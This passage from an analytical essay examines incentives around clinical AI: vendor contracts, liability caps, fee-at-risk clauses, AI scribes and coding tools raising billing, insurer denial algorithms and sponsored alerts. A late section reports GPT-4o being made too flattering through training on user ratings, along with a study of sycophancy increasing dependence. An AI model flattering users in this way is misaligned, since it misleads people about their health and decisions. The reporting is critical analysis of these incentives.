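Thirty days is also too short for a test on new patients. A hospital that sees 40 cases of a disease each quarter will see about 13 in that time. It can instead run the new version on stored records of past cases.

### Paying for harm to patients

ArentFox Schiff says vendors routinely agree to cover claims that their software infringes intellectual property. They typically try to exclude claims about its output, especially if the hospital has customised the software. Some now offer broader protection, with exceptions. Vendors can point out that the hospital controls the data and the staff, and that a doctor makes the final decision. The hospital can reply that it can't inspect or repair the model, and that a vendor which never pays for faults has less reason to prevent them.

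The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends dividing responsibility by cause. For example, the vendor might pay if a sepsis alarm fails to sound because of a flaw in the model, while the hospital might pay if the alarm fails because the hospital connected the wrong laboratory results to it. This seems fair, but somebody has to establish the cause, so the contract should also require records of the model's inputs, version and outputs.

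In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample indemnity, the vendor covers claims arising from the AI's outputs, "subject to Customer's proper use". That condition could remove much of the customer's protection. If proper use means that a doctor checks every output, the vendor can argue that any error which reached a patient resulted from improper use.

A liability cap, the most that a party must pay under the contract, can shrink an indemnity further. If the cap equals one year's fee of $500,000 and a court orders the hospital to pay a patient $2 million, the vendor would cover at most a quarter of the award. Vendors want low caps because one fault can harm patients at many hospitals, and 100 such awards would total $200 million. Epstein Becker Green argues that caps should reflect the clinical risk rather than standard software terms. Some contracts compromise on a "supercap", a higher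 limit for claims such as patient harm. Morgan Lewis suggests that hospitals consider excluding patient-safety events from the cap.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns in its guide against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm, but the guide's sample clause caps them. The clause lifts the limit for data breaches, intellectual property infringement, privacy violations, and gross negligence or willful misconduct. A hospital that copied it could recover all its losses if the vendor leaked a patient's scan, but only a limited sum if the vendor's ordinary negligence caused the software to miss a tumour on that scan. Device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific helped write the guide alongside hospitals, so its sample terms may be closer to a compromise than to a hospital's opening demand.

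### Leaving, and warning others

The same guide suggests letting either side end the contract on 90 days' notice, or on 30 days' notice of a breach that the other side has not fixed. The vendor would then return the hospital's data within 30 days, in a format other systems can read, and provide up to 40 hours of help with the move. Vendors have reason to prefer longer commitments because they recover installation costs over several years, and a hospital may accept one in return for a lower price.

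That discount can hurt customers, because a vendor has less reason to stay reliable when they can't leave for years. Morgan Lewis advises organizations to estimate how much money and time switching would take. They should do this before signing, because a right to leave puts little pressure on a vendor if switching would be too expensive or slow.

The guide's advice on confidentiality could make reputation less useful to buyers. It recommends that contracts keep test results confidential, and its sample clause covers "performance benchmarks". A large hospital with a strong contract may lose little by agreeing, but small hospitals that depend on other people's tests would never see the results. A hospital could ask for an exception that lets it publish its own findings.

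### A fee that depends on results

A vendor has more reason to keep a promise of accuracy if the contract states what breaking it will cost. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause guarantees a level of accuracy but offers a refund only for downtime. A hospital could add a similar refund for missed cases.

A hospital might pay $500,000 a year for a product that detects a disease, under a contract that puts $100,000 of this at risk, $25,000 on each of four quarterly tests. Each quarter, the hospital takes 40 patients with confirmed disease and counts how many the product flagged. The vendor keeps the $25,000 if the product flagged at least 34.

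A product with a true sensitivity of 90% will find 36 on average, but by chance it will find fewer than 34 in about one of every ten quarters. A product with a sensitivity of 75% will fall short of 34 in about nine of every ten. The first vendor should therefore expect to lose about $10,000 a year and the second about $90,000, and each would have to raise its price by that much to be no worse off. Willingness to accept the clause therefore signals quality, as long as vendors know how good their products are.

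The penalty is large enough to discourage a vendor from cutting validation. In the reputation example, that cut could save the vendor $2 million a year. If its product slipped from 90% to 75% as a result, the vendor would lose about $80,000 more a year at each hospital with this clause, so 25 such hospitals would be enough to cancel the savings. The vendor would pay the penalty within months, even if every hospital stayed, so the clause also deters a start-up that may not survive for three years.

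Smaller samples make the clause less effective. The table keeps the pass mark as close to 85% as the numbers allow.

| Confirmed cases per test | Cases the product must find | How often a 90% product fails | How often a 75% product fails | Difference in expected yearly losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | 10% | 90% | $80,000 |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 77% | $64,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 76% | $49,000 |
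| 5 | 4 | 8% | 37% | $29,000 |

The 25-bed rural hospital described earlier would see only about 22 cases a year of a disease that affects 2% of its patients. If it tested the product every quarter on five cases, a poor product would pass nearly two times out of three. A single yearly test on 20 cases, with the whole $100,000 at stake, would separate good products from poor ones much better. But the hospital would wait longer for the result, and a good vendor would have about a one-in-eight chance of losing the full amount.

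With 40 cases a quarter, the hospital could also reserve the right to end the contract after two failed tests in a year. A 90% product would fail that often in about one year out of 20, and a 75% product almost every year.

The vendor could cheat on this test by making its product flag everybody, so the contract must also limit false alarms. The hospital also has to look for disease in patients the product did not flag, because the product will score 100% if only flagged cases are confirmed. These checks take staff time, and the vendor may not trust the hospital's count, because the hospital gets money back whenever the product fails. Epic and the Michigan researchers could not agree on what counted as predicting sepsis, even without a refund at stake. The hospital and vendor would need to define a case in advance and perhaps pay an independent reviewer.

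### Who is liable now

A contract divides losses between the vendor and the hospital, but an injured patient will often start by suing the doctor. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes whether or not AI wrote the draft. Brady found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". One expert told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians "bear the biggest risk" from medical AI generally. Hospitals can also be liable if they fail to vet a tool, train staff to use it or audit it.

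Vendors can be harder to hold responsible. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability partly because its software licence left final medical decisions to doctors, even though patients don't sign such licences.

Medical Economics also cites *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether a manufacturer could use De Novo authorization from the FDA to block broad injury claims. The case did not directly involve AI, and few AI devices have been authorized that way, so such a defence would directly protect few vendors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are moving the other way and concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

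The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move more liability away from doctors. In an issue brief published on October 29, 2026, it assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argued physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the technology's development and use. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

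In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible for harmful errors made by any product it requires doctors to use.

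The AMA has an obvious interest in protecting its members, and not everyone agrees with its position. Its representative Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable. He argued that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. That is a good test, but it doesn't always favour doctors. A doctor can check a scribe's draft of a visit she attended, and a complete legal shield would give her less reason to do so. But she can't correct a triage tool's error about a patient before she knows he has arrived.

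### Vendors that accept liability, and insurance

At least one vendor, Digital Diagnostics, has volunteered to accept "full accountability including legal liability" for its software, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. This makes commercial sense because a primary care clinic that can't check the diagnosis would be reluctant to buy the software if the clinic were liable for mistakes. The vendor can also estimate what its promise will cost, because specialists can examine the same eyes and count the software's errors.

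In its brochure, the company says it assumes liability "for the performance of its AI algorithms". That wording doesn't specify who pays if the clinic takes a bad photograph or never tells the patient to see a specialist. The company also describes its offer as unique, so buyers of other products probably can't expect the same. Retinal screening is still uncommon despite the promise.

A vendor can back its promises with insurance. ArentFox Schiff advises hospitals to require four kinds: cyber liability, technology errors and omissions (which covers failures of a technology product or service), professional liability, and commercial general liability. Each policy should name the hospital as an additional insured. A policy written for customers' financial losses may not cover an injured patient, so hospitals need to read the wording. Doctors should check their own cover too, and AuntMinnie's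 *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports similar advice from the law professor W. Nicholson Price and colleagues. ArentFox Schiff expects insurers to offer more tailored policies as they gain experience with AI claims, which implies that today's policies don't fully fit the risk.

Insurance can also remove the incentive a contract creates. If an insurer covered the quarterly penalties in the example but couldn't tell good products from poor ones, it would have to charge about $50,000 a year to break even on an equal mix. Only poor vendors would find that attractive, and once they were the only customers the price would rise to $90,000, as in Akerlof's market for lemons again. An insurer that tested products first could charge good vendors $10,000 and poor ones $90,000. Vendors would then still have a reason to be reliable, and hospitals could learn something about a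 vendor's reliability from the price of its policy.

### When a promise to pay is not enough

Patients are not parties to the contract. In the fee-at-risk example, the hospital gets $25,000 back when the product misses too many cases, but the patients whose disease it missed get none of it. The refund helps later patients if it leads the vendor to improve the product. But a hospital could accept a weak accuracy warranty for a lower price, and its patients would have no say.

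Small buyers often can't negotiate. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), the physician Erin Silvertooth recalls clicking "I agree" on an update to software she uses in her clinic. Medical Economics (2026) reports that many practices sign without clear answers about who owns the patient data, what happens if the AI contributes to an error, or how they can end the contract. If a practice pays $5,000 a year for software, a lawyer could easily cost more. Small hospitals could negotiate as a group or ask for the terms that a large system obtained, if those terms are not confidential. A law setting minimum terms would help them more, because it would not depend on their bargaining power.

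A vendor's promise to pay is also worth little if the vendor has no money. In another Medical Economics (2026) article, a lawyer estimates that start-ups receive 85% of all investment in health care AI. If a start-up has a one-in-three chance of closing each year, it has about a 30% chance of still existing in three years, when a patient's lawsuit might reach a verdict. Its promise to cover a $1 million loss would then be worth about $300,000 to the hospital, even if it could pay in full while it existed. Insurance helps, but many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the cover may end when the company closes.

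A hospital can protect the quarterly refunds more simply by holding back $25,000 until the product passes each test, so it never has to collect the money from a failing company. Withholding payment won't work for a serious injury, because the damages may exceed everything the hospital would ever have paid the vendor.

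## When what serves the buyer does not serve the patient

Suppose a hospital buys software that searches patients' records for every condition it could add to their bills. The software finds all of these conditions without inventing any. The hospital has checked the results carefully and trusts the software completely, and its revenue rises by $2 million a year. Patients get the same treatment as before, but some pay more because their insurance leaves them a share of each bill, and everyone's premiums go up the next year.

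The first three premises hold in this example. The hospital can tell that the software works, it rewards the vendor by renewing the contract, and a rival product that only seemed to work would soon disappoint the finance department. But the fourth premise, that what buyers reward is good for patients, is false. The hospital and its patients need different things from the software, so we have to specify whether we mean reliable for the hospital or for its patients before we call it reliable.

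No real product is this accurate, but ambient scribes and coding tools can raise revenue in much the same way. A hospital can also measure extra revenue within months, so it can reward that revenue more easily than the detection of hidden disease.

### How a fuller note becomes a higher payment

US insurers pay for most office visits according to five levels of complexity. Since 2021 the level has depended on how difficult the doctor's decisions were or how much time she spent. Suppose a man comes in about his blood pressure, and the doctor renews his prescription and also reviews his stable diabetes. She can bill a level 3 visit if her note covers only the blood pressure, or level 4 if it also covers the diabetes. An AI scribe that records the whole conversation will include the diabetes even if the doctor would have forgotten it.

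Many insurers pay a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, set by the patient's diagnosis-related group. A secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after an operation, can move the stay into a group with a higher payment. Coding software searches laboratory results and notes for such diagnoses.

Extra diagnoses also raise payments in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, but there the money goes to the insurer. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that doctors gain only if their contracts give them a share. An insurer may therefore welcome fuller notes for some patients and object to them for others.

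Vendors sold the early AI scribes as relief for tired clinicians, but they now advertise revenue as well. Dai and colleagues quote a 2025 announcement by the vendor Ambience Healthcare that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". They note that Doximity gives doctors a basic scribe for free, so vendors that charge need to offer more than a transcript. One way is to help customers justify higher billing codes.

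### How much more revenue scribes bring in

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in billing among 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who got access to a scribe with the change among 867 who did not. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set prices.

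Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, although the two groups' billing had followed similar trends beforehand.

Physicians with a scribe also had 0.80 more visits a week, so part of the extra revenue came from providing more care. UCSF puts the rise in billing at 5.8%, and DHInsights puts the rise in visits at 2.8%. If the additional visits brought in about as much as the others, roughly half the new revenue came from more visits and half from billing more for each visit.

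The increase per visit was 0.04 units, or about $1.30. A patient who pays 20% of the bill would owe 26 cents more. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices each year, and the same increase across all of them would cost $1.3 billion. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase per visit reflected additional services or more accurate coding, and how much was upcoding, or billing for more complexity than the patient's condition or care justifies.

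A later study of five health systems found a smaller gain. Clinicians with scribes had 0.49 more visits a week and brought in $167 more a month, according to Advisory Board (2026). The researchers warned that health systems could waste the time scribes save by filling it with more visits instead of better care (The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*).

Vendors promote figures several times higher. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) mentions a health system that earned an extra $1,004 per provider per month, but that number comes from a KLAS report on the scribe vendor Suki, hosted on Suki's website. Ambience claims $13,000 per clinician per year.

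| Evidence | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Study of five health systems | About $2,000 |
| UCSF study | $3,044 |
| KLAS report on a Suki customer | About $12,000 |
| Ambience's claim | $13,000 |

Vendors have reason to publicise their most successful customers, so a typical hospital should expect figures closer to those in the top two rows. The advertised figures still show what vendors think will persuade a buyer.

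The Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded that providers' use of AI is "increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending". It based this conclusion partly on a private workshop in January 2026 with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Insurers at the workshop described an immediate rise in coding intensity when hospitals switched on AI tools. These accounts come from interested parties. The institute also acknowledges that claims data do not yet show the full effect.

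### Six health systems with scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, 80% of new-patient visits were billed at those levels by 2024.

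Trilliant did not compare these systems with others that had no scribes. Its earlier research found that billing was rising in physicians' offices generally, with the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 growing from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, and most of the growth in scribes came near the end of the period. Scribes may have added to the increase, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures by how much.

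Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. But billing could gradually rise without a conspiracy. Each vendor can see for itself that customers like products that raise revenue, and can design its software to suggest the higher code in doubtful cases. Busy doctors might then approve the suggestions in good faith.

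### The insurers' two estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents 34 insurance companies that cover about a third of Americans. In March 2026 it estimated that aggressive coding with AI may account for about $2.3 billion of health spending. That includes at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care and $663 million for hospital stays (Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*).

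Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) describe the inpatient research behind this announcement in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. They examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and counted a stay as complex if its payment group indicated complications or other illnesses. They then calculated what stays in the last year would have cost if the share of complex ones had remained at its 2022–23 level, and attributed the difference from actual costs to coding. They estimate that coding caused about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

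This calculation would also count a real increase in illness as a change in coding. To check for that, the researchers looked at whether treatment had increased along with the diagnoses. Their main example was anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. The table compares two groups, hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis grew by more than 30% and all other hospitals.

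| | Stays with anaemia coded, 2022 → 2025 | Stays with a transfusion, 2022 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% → 12.3% | 0.8% → 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% → 8.2% | 1.1% → 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals began with about half as many diagnoses as the others, so they had probably been missing some real cases. Catching up would explain about half of their increase, but the rest took them well above the other hospitals. Their transfusion rate fell from one for every five diagnoses to one for every ten.

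A missing transfusion does not prove that a diagnosis was wrong. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, which represents hospital finance staff, says doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation (HFMA's *Payer study* (2026)). Wennberg and colleagues describe an audit that gives better evidence of false diagnoses. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays coded with this anaemia rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. A Blue Cross insurer reviewed maternity cases there and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. But the insurer carried out the audit itself, at one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

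These findings also don't prove that AI was responsible. DHInsights points out that the research did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. For its national figures, the association looked for hospitals whose billing followed the same pattern as known AI users' billing (Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*). A hospital that had hired more human coders could match that pattern.

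In September, the association released another estimate, of $942 million in extra costs to its member companies between 2023 and 2025. About 70% came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The researchers again looked at anaemia, including after major bowel surgery, and found more diagnoses without a corresponding increase in transfusions. If the companies passed the whole cost on to the people they insure, each person would pay about $8 over the period.

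We can't tell from the September figure whether the problem has shrunk since March, because the two estimates cover different spending. The association's staff were also cautious about the cause. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, said several factors contribute to coding intensity and AI tools are "playing a role". In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), the association's Razia Hashmi accepts that some of the coding may be correct, though she thinks upcoding is more likely.

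### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated. It argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and that coding rules have changed. Hospitals also have legal duties to code accurately, and the association says AI helps them do so. Vendors say their tools correct years of incomplete notes, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

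Some of this is persuasive, since moving simple operations to outpatient clinics would leave sicker patients in hospital even if nobody changed how they coded. But the association's main measure of illness, the case-mix index, is weak evidence because it depends partly on hospitals' diagnosis codes. The index rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, but upcoding would raise it too. An ageing population also can't explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

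The hospitals accuse insurers of the same thing. The hospitals' fact sheet cites a 2025 finding by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage insurers. This shows that insurers also add diagnoses when they get paid for them, though it doesn't rebut the insurers' evidence about hospitals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, has no such stake in the dispute. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) says few independent studies have tested the accuracy of these tools and their overall effect on spending is uncertain. If spending rises, insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers will pay for it.

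### What the billing data cannot separate

More anaemia diagnoses could mean that more mothers lost a lot of blood, or that doctors used to leave real cases out of their notes. Hospitals might also be adding mild cases that need no treatment, or cases that don't exist. Insurance claims show the codes and treatments, but not the patient's actual condition. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told a conference that the truth is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher charges for the same care, HFMA reports.

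An independent reviewer could learn more by checking a random sample of records from hospitals before and after they adopted AI, and from hospitals that never did. Trilliant points out that scribes make such an audit easier because they record what the doctor and patient said. But GAO notes that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts. Patients may prefer this for privacy, though it makes their bills harder to check.

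The fourth premise would fail even if an audit found every diagnosis correct. According to Bot Mutiny, the health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the newly coded diagnoses are legitimate but some "don't influence the patient's care". A patient who pays more because the hospital recorded such a condition is in the same position as the patients in the thought experiment.

Fuller notes could also help patients. Dai and colleagues suggest that recording a chronic illness reliably might lead to earlier treatment. More accurate coding could send more money to clinics with the sickest patients. But a false diagnosis may stay in a patient's record and mislead the next doctor who reads it. The UCSF study, the Trilliant analysis and the insurers' estimates all measured billing, not whether patients' health improved.

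### Why clinics keep buying

Insurers have begun to pay less for complex visits. In October 2025 Cigna started automatically lowering many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues.

If scribes raise billing by 3% at most clinics and insurers respond by cutting everyone's rates by about 3%, a clinic with a scribe earns about what it did before but now has to pay for the scribe. A clinic without one loses about 3% of its revenue, which gives it a strong reason to buy. The Peterson Health Technology Institute worries that such cuts will fall hardest on small, rural and independent providers, which are less likely to have the tools.

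The vendor gains customers even though patients get nothing from the extra billing. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race", in which both sides buy expensive technology that has nothing to do with appropriate care. Medicare head Mehmet Oz also expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, though he thinks long-term savings will justify the increase (Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Those savings would reach patients only if insurers or the government passed them on.

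### When an insurer buys a tool to limit care

Insurers have the opposite incentive from hospitals, because they usually save money when they pay for less care. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for example, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home. In 2023 STAT reported that managers at the subsidiary naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate. A tool used this way will look accurate even if its estimates are wrong, because staff make the stays match them.

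In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company had used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps plan a patient's care.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members and its duty to treat them fairly. He did not decide whether nH Predict had wrongly ended anyone's care. In an article about the 2026 billing dispute, DistilINFO reports that UnitedHealth and Cigna both face lawsuits over the alleged use of algorithms to deny insurance claims.

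Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not the tool's error rate. Appeals may also miss many wrong denials. Across Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appeal 12% of denials of advance approval, and 82% of those appeals succeed, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. Out of 1,000 denials, about 98 are reversed and 902 stand. If a quarter of the 902 were wrong, more than 200 people would have gone without care they were entitled to, or paid for it themselves.

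Patients can gain from some limits on care. Requiring advance approval may cut medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, according to the same institute, and lower spending can mean lower premiums. Some patients also recover better at home than in a nursing home. A tool designed for patients would also screen, just as thoroughly, for people who need a longer stay than usual, but the insurer has little financial reason to pay for that feature.

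Blue Cross companies also use AI to review claims, but Chalker says a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial. That protects patients only if the clinician has enough time to examine the case and is free to disagree with the software. Her review may add little protection if she has a target to meet.

### When a sponsor pays to shape advice

Sometimes neither the doctor nor the patient pays for the software. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, attracted many small practices with a free patient record system and made money by selling advertising. It also sold drug companies influence over the alerts the system showed doctors during visits.

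In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice. The company admitted that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, later identified as Purdue Pharma, which paid nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted doctors to assess and treat patients' pain. The alert's list of treatment options included the long-acting opioids that Purdue sold. According to prosecutors, drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind such alerts, decide when the alerts would appear and write some of the text.

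The software showed the pain alert about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, which was what its sponsor needed. Doctors had little reason to suspect the alert because it looked like ordinary medical guidance. A clinic testing the system would have found that the alerts appeared at the right moments and linked to real guidelines, but it would not have discovered the problem unless it knew who had paid for the alerts.

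Some AI reference tools for doctors now depend on advertising too. OpenEvidence answers medical questions from published research and is free to US doctors because advertisers, including drug companies, pay for it. Doximity, which offers the free scribe, earns much of its revenue from drug companies' marketing. Selling labelled advertisements is very different from secretly selling control of the advice, as Practice Fusion did, and neither company's business model is evidence that it does the same. Free access also helps doctors in small clinics that could not afford a subscription.

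An advertiser has more to gain from influencing the answer than from buying ad space beside it. An AI tool's answer could favour a sponsor's drug without containing anything false, by mentioning the drug first or citing a study in which it did well. A single doctor would struggle to notice this, since each answer might be defensible. An outside tester could ask the same questions thousands of times, with and without a sponsor's campaign running, and compare how often the drug appears.

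### When the user wants a pleasing answer

A member of the public who uses a health chatbot is often also the patient, which should bring the vendor's interests closer to the patient's. But people may prefer a reassuring answer to one that is good for them. Someone with chest pain, for example, may welcome being told that it is indigestion, even if the cause is more serious.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because the update had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users in early comparisons had liked the update, and OpenAI released it. A company that relied only on its customers' reactions would have seen no reason to withdraw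 it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the preference for flattery with people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiments did not concern medical advice, where people may care more about the truth.

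A chatbot that pleases its users can also help them. People may tell a friendly chatbot about symptoms they would be embarrassed to mention to a doctor. The risk comes from rewarding the vendor for how long people talk or how often they return. A worried person who asks for reassurance 20 times a day is then a better customer than one who sees a doctor and stops asking.

Subscriptions weaken this incentive because a subscriber pays the same for one question or a thousand, though the company still wants her to renew. Advertising strengthens the incentive. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not show them near conversations about health. This keeps a drug company from buying space next to a question about symptoms. But a user who comes to rely on ChatGPT for health advice may also use it more for shopping and travel, where OpenAI earns money from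 advertising.

### When the interests coincide

Vendors have more reason to serve patients when the buyer pays for bad outcomes. In January 2026 Medicare began a programme that sets hundreds of hospitals a target price for certain operations, such as hip replacements, and the following 30 days of care. A hospital that keeps costs below the target can earn a bonus, and one that exceeds it may eventually owe Medicare money. If software spots an infected wound early, the patient avoids a serious illness and the hospital doesn't bear the cost of a readmission. But the programme gives the hospital no such reason to prevent a hip replacement from failing two years later. The target is also higher for patients whose records show them to be sicker, so the hospital could still gain by recording more diagnoses.

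It also helps if patients can refuse a product or go elsewhere. RadNet, the imaging company that owns DeepHealth, offers women an additional AI reading of their mammogram for about $40. A woman can decline it or choose another centre, so RadNet has to persuade her that it is worth the money. But a man in a nursing home whose insurer stops paying for his care can't switch insurers that week. Even the woman's choice is limited, because she can easily compare prices but can't tell which centre's software finds more cancers.

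Patients and buyers can act on harm they can see. If an image-reading device misses a broken wrist, the wrist usually goes on hurting, the patient returns, and another X-ray shows the fracture. The hospital can then trace the patient's complaint to the device and raise it with the vendor. A patient whose bill is larger because software suggested an extra diagnosis can see the total, but probably won't know about the software's role or that the same visit would once have cost less. Participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop proposed making providers disclose when AI helped to code a bill. Insurers and regulators could then look for sudden increases, and patients given the same information could ask whether anyone had treated the condition they were paying for.
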